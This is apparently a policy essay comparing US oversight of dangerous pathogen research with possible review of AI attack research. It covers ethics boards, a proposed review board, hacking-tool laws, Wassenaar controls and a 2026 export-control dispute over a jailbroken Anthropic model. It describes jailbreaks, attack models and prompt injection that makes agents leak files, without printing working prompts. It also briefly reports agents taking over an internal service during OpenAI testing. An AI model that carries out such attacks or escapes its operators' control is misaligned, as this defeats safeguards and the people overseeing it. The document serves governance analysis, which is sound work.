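Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, called in 2014 for a moratorium on research meant to create new pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The strongest argument for their side is that a pandemic could kill people anywhere who never agreed to the experiment, and nobody could reverse it. Good laboratories also make mistakes. In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing they were dead. A month later, researchers found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a government cold room. Gillum and colleagues cite a 2025 book by Nicholas Evans, who argues that some experiments are indefensible because no precaution can fully allow for human error and systemic failure.

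On this view, even a very small chance of disaster can outweigh a project's benefits. Suppose a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people. Its expected toll is 100 deaths a year, so it would have to save more than 100 lives a year to be worthwhile. But if the annual chance is 1 in a billion, the expected toll falls to one death per century. The argument therefore depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well.

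Critics who want stricter control have supported some new rules more than others. Inglesby called the 2024 policy "a big and important step forward", as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported. Lipsitch cautiously supported the May 2025 executive order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. He later warned that officials could be too permissive or too restrictive in carrying out the 2026 policy.

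Many virologists think the rules already reach too far. Michael Imperiale, Arturo Casadevall and a co-author argued in 2018 that, under strict safety and security measures, enhancement experiments can yield important insights into how viruses evolve and cause disease, and how to make vaccines. Viruses also change in nature. In the United States, 41 people caught H5N1 from commercial dairy herds between 2024 and December 2025, and researchers are watching for mutations that would help it spread between people. The 2012 ferret experiments identified the types of mutation that could do so. Lipsitch and others have proposed safer substitutes for the most dangerous viruses, but virologists reply that substitutes often differ in the behavior they need to study.

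The evidence for these benefits is stronger for knowledge than for medicine. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report said the research had advanced scientific understanding, though one called the advances only incremental. The experts split four to four on whether the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One supporter said researchers had used it to grow the COVID-19 virus quickly for vaccine tests. An opponent said that developers respond to threats found in nature, and that a mutation made in a laboratory may never appear in nature.

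The 2026 policy has sharpened virologists' objections. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the government intends it to chill all research on infectious disease. She also says researchers often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down the broad categories of research the policy covers would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather the government invested in safer facilities and better training. Gronvall's claim about the government's intentions is hard to test, but the pauses on antibody research support her concern about the policy's effects.

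GAO and most of the workshop participants take a third view, that oversight is worthwhile but officials have defined it and carried it out poorly. This view can explain both other camps' complaints. When a rule is vague, a cautious university may send harmless work for review while a careless one sends nothing, so the same system can be too strict and too lax at once. The consultant Brenna Doran asks in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what specific gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members. Clearer rules would help with much of this, but they can't settle how much risk is acceptable.

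### How well the recurring arguments hold up

In 2014, Andrew Hebbeler of the White House science office defended having researchers identify their own dangerous work, saying that scientists know their research best and that new concerns may arise after the government's review. In April 2021, an official at a research institution voluntarily told the select-agent programme about planned work that could enhance the COVID-19 virus. By November, the government had added certain hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus to its select-agent list. However, researchers who identify their own work as dangerous face delay and may lose their funding. Gillum and colleagues also cite research that found high-status scientists often resist safety requirements. Self-identification is useful as a first check, but nobody knows how often researchers wrongly clear their own projects.

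Lists of agents are easy to apply but leave gaps. One workshop participant worried that anything left off a list becomes "automatically okay". The government kept the ordinary COVID-19 virus off the select-agent list because the reporting and registration rules would have slowed testing and the development of treatments, and the law limited emergency exemptions to 60 days. It listed only hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus, so when researchers at Boston University combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus in 2022, their work fell outside the programme.

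A risk-based definition closes such gaps, but it leaves thousands of researchers and officials to decide for themselves which research it covers. The workshop participants' request for real examples suggests a sensible compromise, in which the government would keep a broad definition and publish cases that fall inside and outside it.

Critics also object that a funding agency shouldn't review its own grants. The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that under the 2026 policy, agencies will no longer be able to evaluate their own work. The P3CO record supports the objection only in part. GAO's 2023 criticisms concerned referrals and transparency, not the reviewers' independence, and NIH followed the reviewers' advice on both projects whose records GAO examined. Independence probably matters most at the referral stage, because an outside reviewer can't object to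 a proposal that the funder never refers.

Gillum and colleagues report fears that strict federal rules would push research into private or foreign laboratories. This is plausible but largely untested. White House officials couldn't tell GAO how much enhancement research was privately funded, so nobody had a baseline for measuring a shift. A team that loses federal money may stop the research instead, since it would need another funder and a suitable laboratory to continue. Even if research migrates, that could be a reason to widen the rules instead of loosening them. In 2016 the advisory board recommended looking for ways to oversee the most dangerous experiments in the United States, regardless of who paid for them.

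No one knows whether withholding the H5N1 details would have delayed anyone, because both papers were published in 2012. Two teams had made similar viruses at about the same time, so another expert flu laboratory could probably have done the same without reading either paper. Withholding the details might have delayed less skilled groups, which would have needed them more. The lack of any confirmed incident is some evidence that publication didn't lead to disaster, but people with bad intentions could still have learned from the papers.

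### What the 2026 policy tries to repair

Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, calls the new policy a "paradigm shift" towards risk-based oversight. The U.S. government has addressed most of the recurring complaints at least in part, but it has set few measures of success. The last column below lists some possible measures.

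| Complaint | Change in the 2026 policy | What would show success |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers may miss or hide dangerous work | Written attestations, penalties and random audits | A low, published error rate among audited attestations |
| Lists leave gaps | One definition for all harmful microbes and toxins | Universities classify the same proposal alike, and few harmless projects stop |
| Funders review their own grants | A single outside board advises, but funders still decide | Published figures on how often funders reject the board's advice |
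| Reviewers work in secret | The board names its members and reports each year | Reports that explain decisions, and higher public trust in surveys |
| Universities lack guidance | Agencies must issue guidance and answer universities' questions | Guidance that arrives well before universities have to comply |
| Research moves elsewhere | Federally funded institutions report their privately funded projects | Yearly counts that show whether projects move or end |

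The audits could provide the first good measure of how well self-identification works. If the board audited 300 randomly chosen attestations that denied any danger and found no errors, it could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%. That assumes the auditors can recognise an error, which is doubtful while key terms remain vague. The policy does define "potential" as a non-trivial likelihood, which partly addresses GAO's complaint about "reasonably anticipated". The White House science office may also check whether agencies apply the policy consistently.

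The policy requires universities to set up committees and train their researchers every year but provides no money for this. Naming the board's members should help with public trust, but it could expose them to the kind of threats that led the health department to keep its reviewers' names secret. Practitioners have had more say in NIH's separate draft policy on laboratory safety, for which NIH (2026) held six regional listening sessions.

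The policy also includes no measure of any harm it does to useful science, although the White House must review it at least every four years. The board's findings on the paused projects could provide an early measure. If most of the projects can resume unchanged, the suspension will have delayed a good deal of harmless work, but NIH's decision to pause them would seem more reasonable than its critics think if most need substantial changes first.

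## What a review board for attack research would do

Attack research has nothing like the committees and national board that the July 2026 biology policy requires for dangerous pathogen work. Several kinds of ethics review cover some attack research, but most of them focus on a different kind of harm or begin too late.

### The review that already exists

University ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the US, protect people who take part in research. A team that trains one language model to attack another has no human subjects, so its IRB usually has nothing to review. IRBs also may not consider a project's long-range effects on society, as the computer scientist Michael Bernstein explains in *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences.

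An IRB can overlook people even when a study involves them. Researchers once tested whether they could slip security flaws into Linux, a widely used open-source operating system, and experimented on its developers without their consent. Reviewers at a leading conference told them to consult their IRB, which decided that the study did not involve human subjects. The conference accepted the paper, but the researchers withdrew it after widespread criticism.

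Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, recount this case. They also read all 1,154 papers from four leading security conferences in 2024 and interviewed 24 researchers. Of those papers, 839 did not discuss ethics. Of the 1,038 without human subjects, only 52 mentioned a review board's approval. Interviewees said that most boards lack the expertise to judge technical work, and one said that boards commonly take about three months to answer. Researchers in industry or outside the United States may have no board to ask.

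Some attack researchers no longer treat a review board's approval as decisive. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) calls such approval neither strictly necessary nor sufficient. The researchers themselves made the cautious decision to withhold their full database of successful attacks and share it only with the affected developers.

After the Linux case, several security conferences set up research ethics committees. These committees review finished papers, and one interviewee said that by then it is "almost always too late". The authors have already trained the attack model or collected the prompts, and if a committee keeps their paper out of the conference, they can still post it online.

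Conferences' written ethics rules have become stricter. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, updated 2026) compares the 2026 rules of six security conferences. All six may reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX Security, the strictest, requires authors to list their precautions or the harms they have left unaddressed. None requires every author to discuss misuse, and only two ask for it where relevant.

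Happe and Cito also audited 54 papers that present AI agents able to break into computer systems. Of these, 57% acknowledged that someone could misuse the agent, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse, such as restricting access. By contrast, 91% described how they had protected their own experiments. Half released their code or the prompts that drive the agent. Nine papers described getting around a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's developer. The audit covers only what authors wrote, so some may have taken precautions they didn't describe.

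Language-model researchers seem no more careful than security researchers in general. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that research on the security of language models had largely failed to adopt cybersecurity's ethical norms. In a survey for *Thorny Roses* (2023), a large share of language-technology researchers said they did nothing to prevent misuse of their work. Many had never used the ethics support their institutions offered.

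Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review starts much earlier. It has influence mainly because researchers get no money from participating funders until they complete it (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, *Ethics and Society Review*, 2021). Applicants explain who their project could harm and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines comments, and the applicants revise their plans. If the risk still looks too high, the panel tells the funder.

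By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals for AI research worth over $67 million, according to Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2024). Deliberate misuse came up in 61% of the institute's projects. One team wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that someone could use its tool to find poisons. The panel asked for stronger precautions than the team had proposed. The team consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the panel, which then developed a framework for such cases. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which ran its drug-discovery model in reverse, had no such discussion until after the experiment. However, the people who run the review wrote this account, and don't say how many projects the panel has opposed.

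Companies can also review their own work, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group did with the misuse-tuned gpt-oss, though an industry researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that companies usually have no ethics department to consult. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, has published a much fuller internal procedure for its biosecurity centre in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025). Researchers submit a form that takes under 30 minutes with their proposal. Within eight weeks of starting, they fill in a second form that takes about an hour. They complete both again before publication. They score the likelihood and impact of misuse from 1 to 5, and a grid converts the scores into a risk group. A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact may go ahead, but RAND would publish the results without the methods or sensitive data.

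For hard cases, RAND's managers can convene a board of internal and external experts, but the managers decide. According to the framework, its grid can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same band, even though the second makes the expected harm a hundred times as large.

### Proposals to borrow from biology

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) makes the most detailed case for applying biology's rules on dual-use research of concern (DURC) to AI. It gives a counterpart in language models for each of the seven effects that trigger review in biology. Making a vaccine ineffective, for example, corresponds to outpacing defences such as fact-checking software. Widening the range of species a pathogen can infect corresponds to making models so cheap that many more people can misuse them.

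On this reading, language-model research in general can count as DURC. Grinbaum and Adomaitis don't want to prohibit it. They want developers to test their models, partly through independent red teaming, and to publish the results with each model, but they don't say who should review the attacks that red teaming produces. A board that had to review all language-model research would also have little time for the few artifacts that matter most.

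The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) makes a narrower proposal, that Congress extend federal dual-use oversight to computational research and the private sector in a law aimed at AI that could help create pandemic pathogens. The prohibitions in the July 2026 policy did not apply to most purely computational work, and the policy did not cover most private companies. *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology* (2024), a literature review, found several papers that warned about AI and dual use, but the only preprint it cites for the idea of broadening DURC is Grinbaum and Adomaitis.

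Many of the security researchers whom Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed wanted something closer to what attack research needs, a community-wide ethics body that they could consult while designing a study. One suggestion was that the body approve designs in advance, as happens in psychology. The interviewees did not know who would pay for it or persuade busy people to serve.

### Where pathogens and attack artifacts differ

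| Difference | Pathogens | Attack artifacts | Effect on the case for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Takes materials, equipment and skill | Takes seconds | Stricter review before release |
| Containment | A pathogen can infect staff and spread by itself | A stored file does nothing until someone uses it, but a running agent can get out | Lighter for storage, stricter for live tests |
| Fixes | A new vaccine takes months or years | A developer can often block an attack on a hosted model within weeks, but can't repair downloaded copies | Lighter for hosted models, stricter for open-weight ones |
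| Worst harm | A pandemic that kills millions | Limited by what the target model can help someone do | Lighter for most artifacts |
| People able to do the work | Mostly trained specialists in equipped laboratories | Anyone with a computer, in any country | A board reaches fewer of them |
| Private funding | About a quarter of US research on human pathogens | Most work at leading AI developers | Grant conditions have less force |
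| Speed | Projects often last years | Developers replace models every few months | Long reviews do more damage |

The difference in copying matters even when biologists publish too much. According to RAND's framework, al-Qaeda started an anthrax programme guided by articles in scientific journals. The group set up a laboratory but never carried out the large-scale attack it planned. Someone who reads a published paper on a pathogen still has most of the work to do, while someone who copies a published jailbreak prompt has almost no jailbreaking left to do.

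A jailbreak can't do more harm than the target model's help makes possible. For most models, the worst case is far less severe than a pandemic. That limit rises as models improve. A universal jailbreak for a model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon would carry some of the same risk as the weapon research.

Fixes for AI models are quicker than vaccines but less complete. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that the institute could still jailbreak every leading model, but that for some models the time this took had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A board could therefore assume that a developer will make a published attack harder to use, but not that the danger will disappear.

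For a board, the hardest differences from biology are the number of people involved and who pays them. The US government keeps a register of people with access to the most dangerous biological agents, but nobody could draw up a similar list of people able to write a jailbreak. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that the usual pressure through government grants won't work on privately funded developers, and that rules in one country won't stop misuse in another. Private funding is a smaller problem in biology, where the US government has asked a working group to look at further rules for privately funded research.

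These differences favour a board that has a narrower remit than biology's and is stricter about releasing attack models and datasets than about building them. They also mean the board would need some influence other than grants.

### Ninety days in the life of a model

The national board for pathogen research should answer within 90 days, after the university finishes its own analysis. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had used GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6, and by November Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. If a developer releases its next model after 120 days, a 90-day review that begins at launch leaves 30 days in which the research applies to the newest model.

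The harm from a delayed review depends on what work it holds up. A developer that can't start an attack exercise for 90 days will either delay its product or release it with weaker protection. Releasing it with weaker protection is worse for the public than most of the risks a review could prevent.

Waiting to publish does less harm, because researchers who report a jailbreak privately already expect an embargo of a few months, and the board could do its review in that time. If the developer fixes or replaces the model in the meantime, the attack becomes less dangerous to publish. But attacks on open-weight models and correct answers about weapons stay useful after 90 days.

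A board could therefore have two deadlines. It might, for example, have ten working days to object to building an attack model, and until the end of the embargo to decide on publication. If it missed the first deadline, work could begin under standard security rules. The most dangerous releases should require explicit approval, even if the board missed the second deadline.

### What would trigger a review

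A board could select cases by subject, scale, capability or severity. Subject is the easiest test to apply, because researchers know from the start whether their project concerns weapons. But it would select ClearHarm's 179 questions, which help attackers very little, and miss a powerful attack model trained on ordinary office tasks. Scale is also easy to measure, but one universal jailbreak can be more useful to an attacker than thousands of weak prompts.

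Capability, or what an artifact can do against current models, is a better test for attack models, but before training, researchers can only estimate it. Severity, on a scale like Anthropic's, is closest to what the public cares about, but nobody can rate an attack that doesn't exist yet, and the raters may want a low score.

The board would need different tests at different stages. Before work begins, it could review plans to train an attack model against leading commercial systems, or to collect correct answers about weapons that could kill many people. Before release, it could review anything above a set severity. Researchers on any project would also have to report any unexpectedly powerful attack. Biosafety staff struggled with vague definitions in the 2024 pathogen policy, so an AI board should publish examples of projects that do and don't need review.

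### Members, powers and secrets

The board would need people who attack models for a living, engineers who build safeguards, and academics who study both. It would also need specialists in biology, chemistry and hacking to judge whether a model's answers are dangerous, a lawyer, and someone from outside the large institutions who knows how independent researchers work. An employee of the company whose model is under attack should give evidence but not vote. Decisions should need a majority, because unanimity gives the most cautious member a veto, a problem James Diggans saw with the DNA-screening study.

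RAND's timetable would suit much of this work, with a short form at the start, a fuller one once the researchers know what they are making, and a final check before publication. The board should also answer questions between these stages. Snyder and co-authors, cited in RAND's framework, say that the US biosecurity advisory board was meant to give this kind of help on call. Researchers rarely consulted it, and it has not offered the service since the H5N1 dispute.

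In most cases, the board could ask for modest changes, such as testing on a purpose-built model instead of a product that people use. It could require researchers to notify every affected developer, remove working prompts from a paper or restrict access to the data. In serious cases, it could delay publication or require researchers to keep a trained model private. It should be able to stop a project or order deletion only when no lesser measure would contain the danger.

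Someone would have to enforce the board's orders. A funder can withhold money, an employer can discipline its staff, and a conference can reject a paper. A researcher who depends on none of them can ignore the board unless the law requires compliance.

The board must not become the best place to steal attacks. Members could inspect an attack model on its owner's computers, where they could run tests but not copy the weights. The board would keep a register of which attack models and datasets exist, who holds them and what conditions apply. The biology policy suggests non-disclosure agreements for committee members who see sensitive material, and the board's members could sign similar ones as long as they could still report misconduct. An expert whom RAND consulted warned that once information reaches a government, it is very hard to limit who else sees it.

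The biology policy doesn't include an appeals process. An AI board needs one, because a wrong refusal could end a student's project or hide a flaw that customers should know about. A separate panel of three could hear appeals from the researcher or an affected developer within two weeks, and the artifact would stay private in the meantime.

The board should publish a yearly count of applications, decisions, appeals and known leaks, along with the typical waiting time. Separate figures for companies, universities and independent researchers would show whether it treats them differently. Sri Ramulu and colleagues mention a proposal for conference committees to publish anonymised decisions. The board could do the same, provided its summaries left out the attacks.

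### Three cases under the biology policy's steps

Three cases show how the biology policy's steps would work for attacks on language models, which the policy does not apply to. The steps involve the researcher's written statement, the institution's committee, the national board, and the duty to stop and report.

One part of the policy prohibits research intended to produce a dangerous outcome and permits, after review, only research that might produce one. Red teaming is always intended to produce successful attacks, so this rule would prohibit it. An AI board would have to drop the prohibition and ask instead whether the researchers need the artifact and can contain it.

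A company that trains an in-house attack model, as OpenAI did, needs no grant, so under the biology policy's approach nobody could require a statement or a review. If a law required both, the company's committee would consist largely of employees with an interest in the product, so most of the useful scrutiny would have to come from the national board. That board could catch poor storage, forgotten checkpoints or a partner with too much access, but it could also delay the hardening of the product by three months or more.

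A review board would probably miss an accident in a test whose plan looked safe. The duty to stop and report might help more. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, and testing resumed two days later. If a 24-hour reporting rule had covered loss of control over an agent, outsiders would have known about the takeover before testing resumed.

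Another case is a university team that trains a small attack model on a federal grant and plans to publish its weights but withhold its best prompts, as *David vs. Goliath* did. The team would declare the risk, and the university would need a committee of five knowledgeable people without a conflict of interest. Few universities are likely to have five such experts in jailbreaking, so universities might have to share a committee.

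A competent board would ask why the team planned to release a model that can write more prompts like the ones the team was withholding. The board might overlook the paper itself, which could contain enough detail for another group to train the same model. The review could also make the team miss a conference deadline. Refusing the grant would not necessarily stop the work, because attack models can be cheap to train. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the *David vs. Goliath* attack model would have cost about $470.

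In the third case, a researcher at an AI safety training programme was building a tool in 2025 for research on monitoring AI agents, and planned to release its code. In September the researcher wondered whether someone could misuse one of the tool's prompts. After two or three hours of changes, the prompt was a reliable universal jailbreak for one model. Within about three days, it worked on three of the four leading models tested.

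The researcher withheld the prompt and reported it to developers, and published test results and a redacted description in 2026. Between 84% and 100% of harmful requests succeeded on the nine most vulnerable of the 23 models tested. No request fully succeeded on three newer Anthropic models. Some developers fixed the problem, while others released new models with the same weakness.

Under the biology policy's steps, the researcher could honestly have stated at the start that the project posed no such danger. No board would then have seen the project unless that statement was picked for audit. An auditor who read only the project's aims would have found nothing wrong. The duty to stop and report would have applied only after the researcher noticed the danger, and by then the researcher was already acting responsibly.

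A board would have been most useful from that point on. The researcher had trouble finding the right contacts, since some developers had no way to receive such reports and others had conflicting rules. A board could have contacted all of them at once and advised on what to redact, which the researcher felt very unsure about. A 90-day review would have caused little delay, because the public account came out months later anyway. But keeping the prompt secret offered limited protection, since someone else independently published a similar jailbreak.

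The biology policy can penalise researchers who fail to recognise a dangerous result. In this case, such a penalty might have encouraged the researcher to say nothing. Snyder and co-authors propose an authority that would combine graduated penalties with a way to report without punishment. That would suit attack research better, because the board would depend on researchers to report what they made by accident.

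### Delay, capture, evasion and paperwork

Researchers have good reason to expect delays, since some already wait a long time for IRB decisions. Firm deadlines would help only if the board had enough paid staff to meet them. If it relied on volunteers, a busy month could hold up defensive research while attackers kept working.

Large companies might also come to control the board. They employ many of the experts, could easily supply its budget, and have an interest in hiding embarrassing flaws. Long forms burden a small team more than a company with a compliance department. Public funding, a maximum embargo and rules on conflicts of interest would reduce the risk of company control but not remove it, because many independent experts work with the large developers or hope to.

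Independent researchers could avoid the board. A hobbyist who wants attention can post a jailbreak within minutes, so a board might slow down careful researchers without affecting careless ones. This is a strong objection to reviewing individual prompts, but a weaker one to reviewing artifacts like GPT-Red, which few groups could make. A board could also attract independent researchers by offering help with disclosure, public credit and perhaps payment.

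Symbolic compliance may be the most likely failure. Of the 31 papers in Happe and Cito's audit that acknowledged the risk of misuse, 77% reported no concrete measure against it. They expect that authors could satisfy most of the 2026 conference rules by describing harms without preventing any. Some of Sri Ramulu and colleagues' interviewees already complain of standard ethics paragraphs that mean little. Grinbaum and Adomaitis see some symbolic value in calling AI research dual-use, because politicians would then see that it matters. This supports adopting the label but not building a board. A board could guard against empty statements by comparing a sample of released files with what the researchers had promised.

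### Reviewing only the most serious cases

Under a lighter system, every attack researcher would fill in a short form, and only the most serious projects would go to the board. Suppose a field has 1,000 projects a year, and a full review takes 40 hours of expert time. Reviewing every project would take 40,000 hours. If researchers filled in a half-hour form for each project and 5% of projects went on to full review, the total would fall to 2,500 hours.

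The threshold could cover universal jailbreaks for leading closed models, attack models that outperform human experts at attacking current products, and collections of correct answers about weapons of mass harm. Most academic papers would fall below it. The companies that produce the most powerful artifacts would have to explain the most, which is fairer than giving a student and a large developer the same paperwork.

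A threshold also creates an incentive to score just below it, so the board would need to check some of the forms itself. Several artifacts that are each below the threshold could also combine into one above it. FAR.AI's toolkit found universal jailbreaks by recombining known techniques, and a board that looked at each technique separately might have passed them all.

The short form should also go to people who build tools for studying how models misbehave, even if they don't consider their work attack research. It should ask how long a skilled person would need to turn the tool into a working attack, and whether anyone has tried. The researcher with the monitoring tool checked this without a form, but someone else might not think to.

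## Criminal law, export controls and AI statutes

A review board could bind hobbyists and privately funded companies only if a law gave it that authority. Legislators already have experience with tools that serve both attackers and defenders, because security staff often test computers with the same programs that are used to break into them. Whether handling such a tool is a crime depends mostly on the person's intent, while export restrictions depend mostly on what the tool is and who receives it.

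### Hacking tools and criminal intent

The Budapest Convention of 2001 is the main international treaty on computer crime. Its article 6, reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), requires member countries to criminalise making, selling, obtaining, distributing or possessing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access to a computer system, illegal interception of data, or interference with data or systems. The person must act without right and intend that someone use the program for one of these offences. The article expressly exempts tools for the authorised testing or protection of a system.

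The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* says the drafters rejected a ban limited to tools built exclusively for crime because prosecutors could rarely have proved exclusivity, making the ban almost impossible to enforce. They also rejected a ban on every tool, because guilt would then have depended entirely on the defendant's state of mind. They compromised by covering tools designed primarily for crime, a limit they expected to exclude most dual-use tools, and by also requiring direct intent. A researcher who merely foresees that a stranger might misuse a published tool does not have direct intent.

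The report also notes that a country may require someone to possess several such items before it prosecutes, because the number helps to prove intent. Red teams hold thousands of attacks for innocent reasons, so for them the number is poor evidence of intent.

Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, added in 2006, makes it a crime to make or supply an article intending that it be used for a computer-misuse offence, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" that way. The section has no express exemption for testers. Security researchers objected that somebody is likely to misuse almost any good testing tool. In response, the Crown Prosecution Service issued guidance telling prosecutors to consider, among other things, whether the article is widely used for lawful purposes. The guidance helps testers but doesn't bind courts.

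Section 202c of Germany's Criminal Code, in force since 2007, makes it a crime to prepare to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit such an offence. Some German researchers took their tools offline in response. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints from people who worked with dual-use tools, because the section did not threaten them. The court held that a program is covered only if someone developed or altered it for criminal use and that purpose is outwardly apparent, so being suitable for crime is not enough.

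All three rules depend on an underlying offence against a computer system, and many AI attacks may not involve one. Someone who gets a public chatbot to describe a weapon has permission to use the chatbot, even if the request breaks the developer's terms. The attack also doesn't take or alter anyone's data. Most jailbreaks and jailbreak datasets therefore probably fall outside these laws, even when the person sharing them has bad intentions.

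Prompt injection fits much better, because an injection that makes an agent leak its user's files looks a lot like illegal access. A model trained to write such injections could count as a program designed for that offence, in which case OpenAI's GPT-Red would be lawful because it is used in authorised testing. A thief who copied it to attack other companies would not have that protection. A British researcher who published a similar model, believing that criminals would probably use it, would be in a more doubtful legal position than a German researcher who did the same. The form of the artifact could also matter, since the British section covers any "program or data" while the German one covers programs, and a prompt in plain English may not be a program.

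Transcripts can be riskier to hold than the attacks that produced them. Under section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist is an offence unless the holder has a reasonable excuse. Academic research can count as a reasonable excuse, but a hobbyist who saves a chatbot's correct instructions for a bomb would find it harder to establish one.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

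The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013, after reports that repressive governments had bought commercial spyware, its members added controls related to "intrusion software". The term means software that evades monitoring or defeats a device's protections to extract or change data or to make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The controls covered the systems that generate, deliver or control intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

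The last item caused most of the controversy. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) observes that intrusion software is implicitly related to software vulnerabilities and exploits, which the arrangement had not previously regulated. A researcher might therefore need an export licence to explain a flaw to a foreign vendor, or even to a foreign colleague in the same office. The US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015 and received hundreds of comments, most of them critical. Some researchers called the controls a prior restraint on publication and compared them with the US restrictions on encryption software in the 1990s. They also warned that a list of exemptions would miss much of what defenders do.

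In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The American negotiators included outside specialists such as Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. The correction took four years, and an AI developer may release a dozen models in that time.

An ordinary jailbreak doesn't easily fit the definition of intrusion software, because it changes what a model writes without defeating the protections of the device that runs it. A prompt injection that extracts data comes closer. If courts or officials treated such an injection as intrusion software, an attack model would resemble the systems for generating intrusion software, and Wassenaar controls those systems.

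However, export rules generally exempt material that is already public. A researcher might therefore need a licence to send an attack model privately to one vetted colleague abroad, but not to post it for anyone to download. A sensible rule for attack artifacts would do nearly the opposite. The Dutch dispute over Fouchier's H5N1 paper raised the related question of whether publishing is itself an export.

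### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government used export law in an AI red-teaming case for the first time. A June 2 executive order had set up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI developers. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

Within two days, Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and Amazon had told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government learned of this almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of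 every leading model.

On June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in any country. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised the letter would have this effect and rang Lutnick, who replied that it was the goal.

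Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks had reached an impasse. On June 26 a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Accounts of the repair differ. A US official told Axios that Anthropic arrived wanting to prove it had already solved the problem, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA) demanded further fixes. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be accurate, since safeguards can be strong in general and still fail against one technique.

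### The disagreement over severity

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of the order, said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The demonstration it had reviewed uncovered a few minor flaws that were already known. The company warned that recalling a widely used model over such a finding would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic later tested weaker models and found that they could do the same work, which supported its view that the jailbreak was minor.

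Anthropic had asked Moussouris to review Amazon's report. According to Kahn (2026) in *Fortune*, she concluded that the reported behaviour was what defenders most need from an AI model, that nobody could meaningfully fix it, and that trying would only make the model worse for defence. She was partly right. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique almost every time, but it also stopped more innocent programming requests.

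About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Fable 5 was good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and named American and Chinese models that could review code in the same way.

Officials put more weight on Anthropic's response. One told Axios that the company had failed to honour the June 2 order (*They screwed us*, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said Anthropic had prioritised keeping its consumer product available over safety (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*).

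Some grievances were older. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 approved to get Mythos, and that one of them was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether national security was the real motive, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic.

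The public evidence favours Anthropic on marginal uplift, the most important point for judging the jailbreak, but it comes largely from Anthropic and from people who opposed the controls. Axios reports that the government ran its own tests but does not give the results. If officials' real concern was who had access to Mythos, the severity of one jailbreak could not have settled the dispute.

### An order against the model

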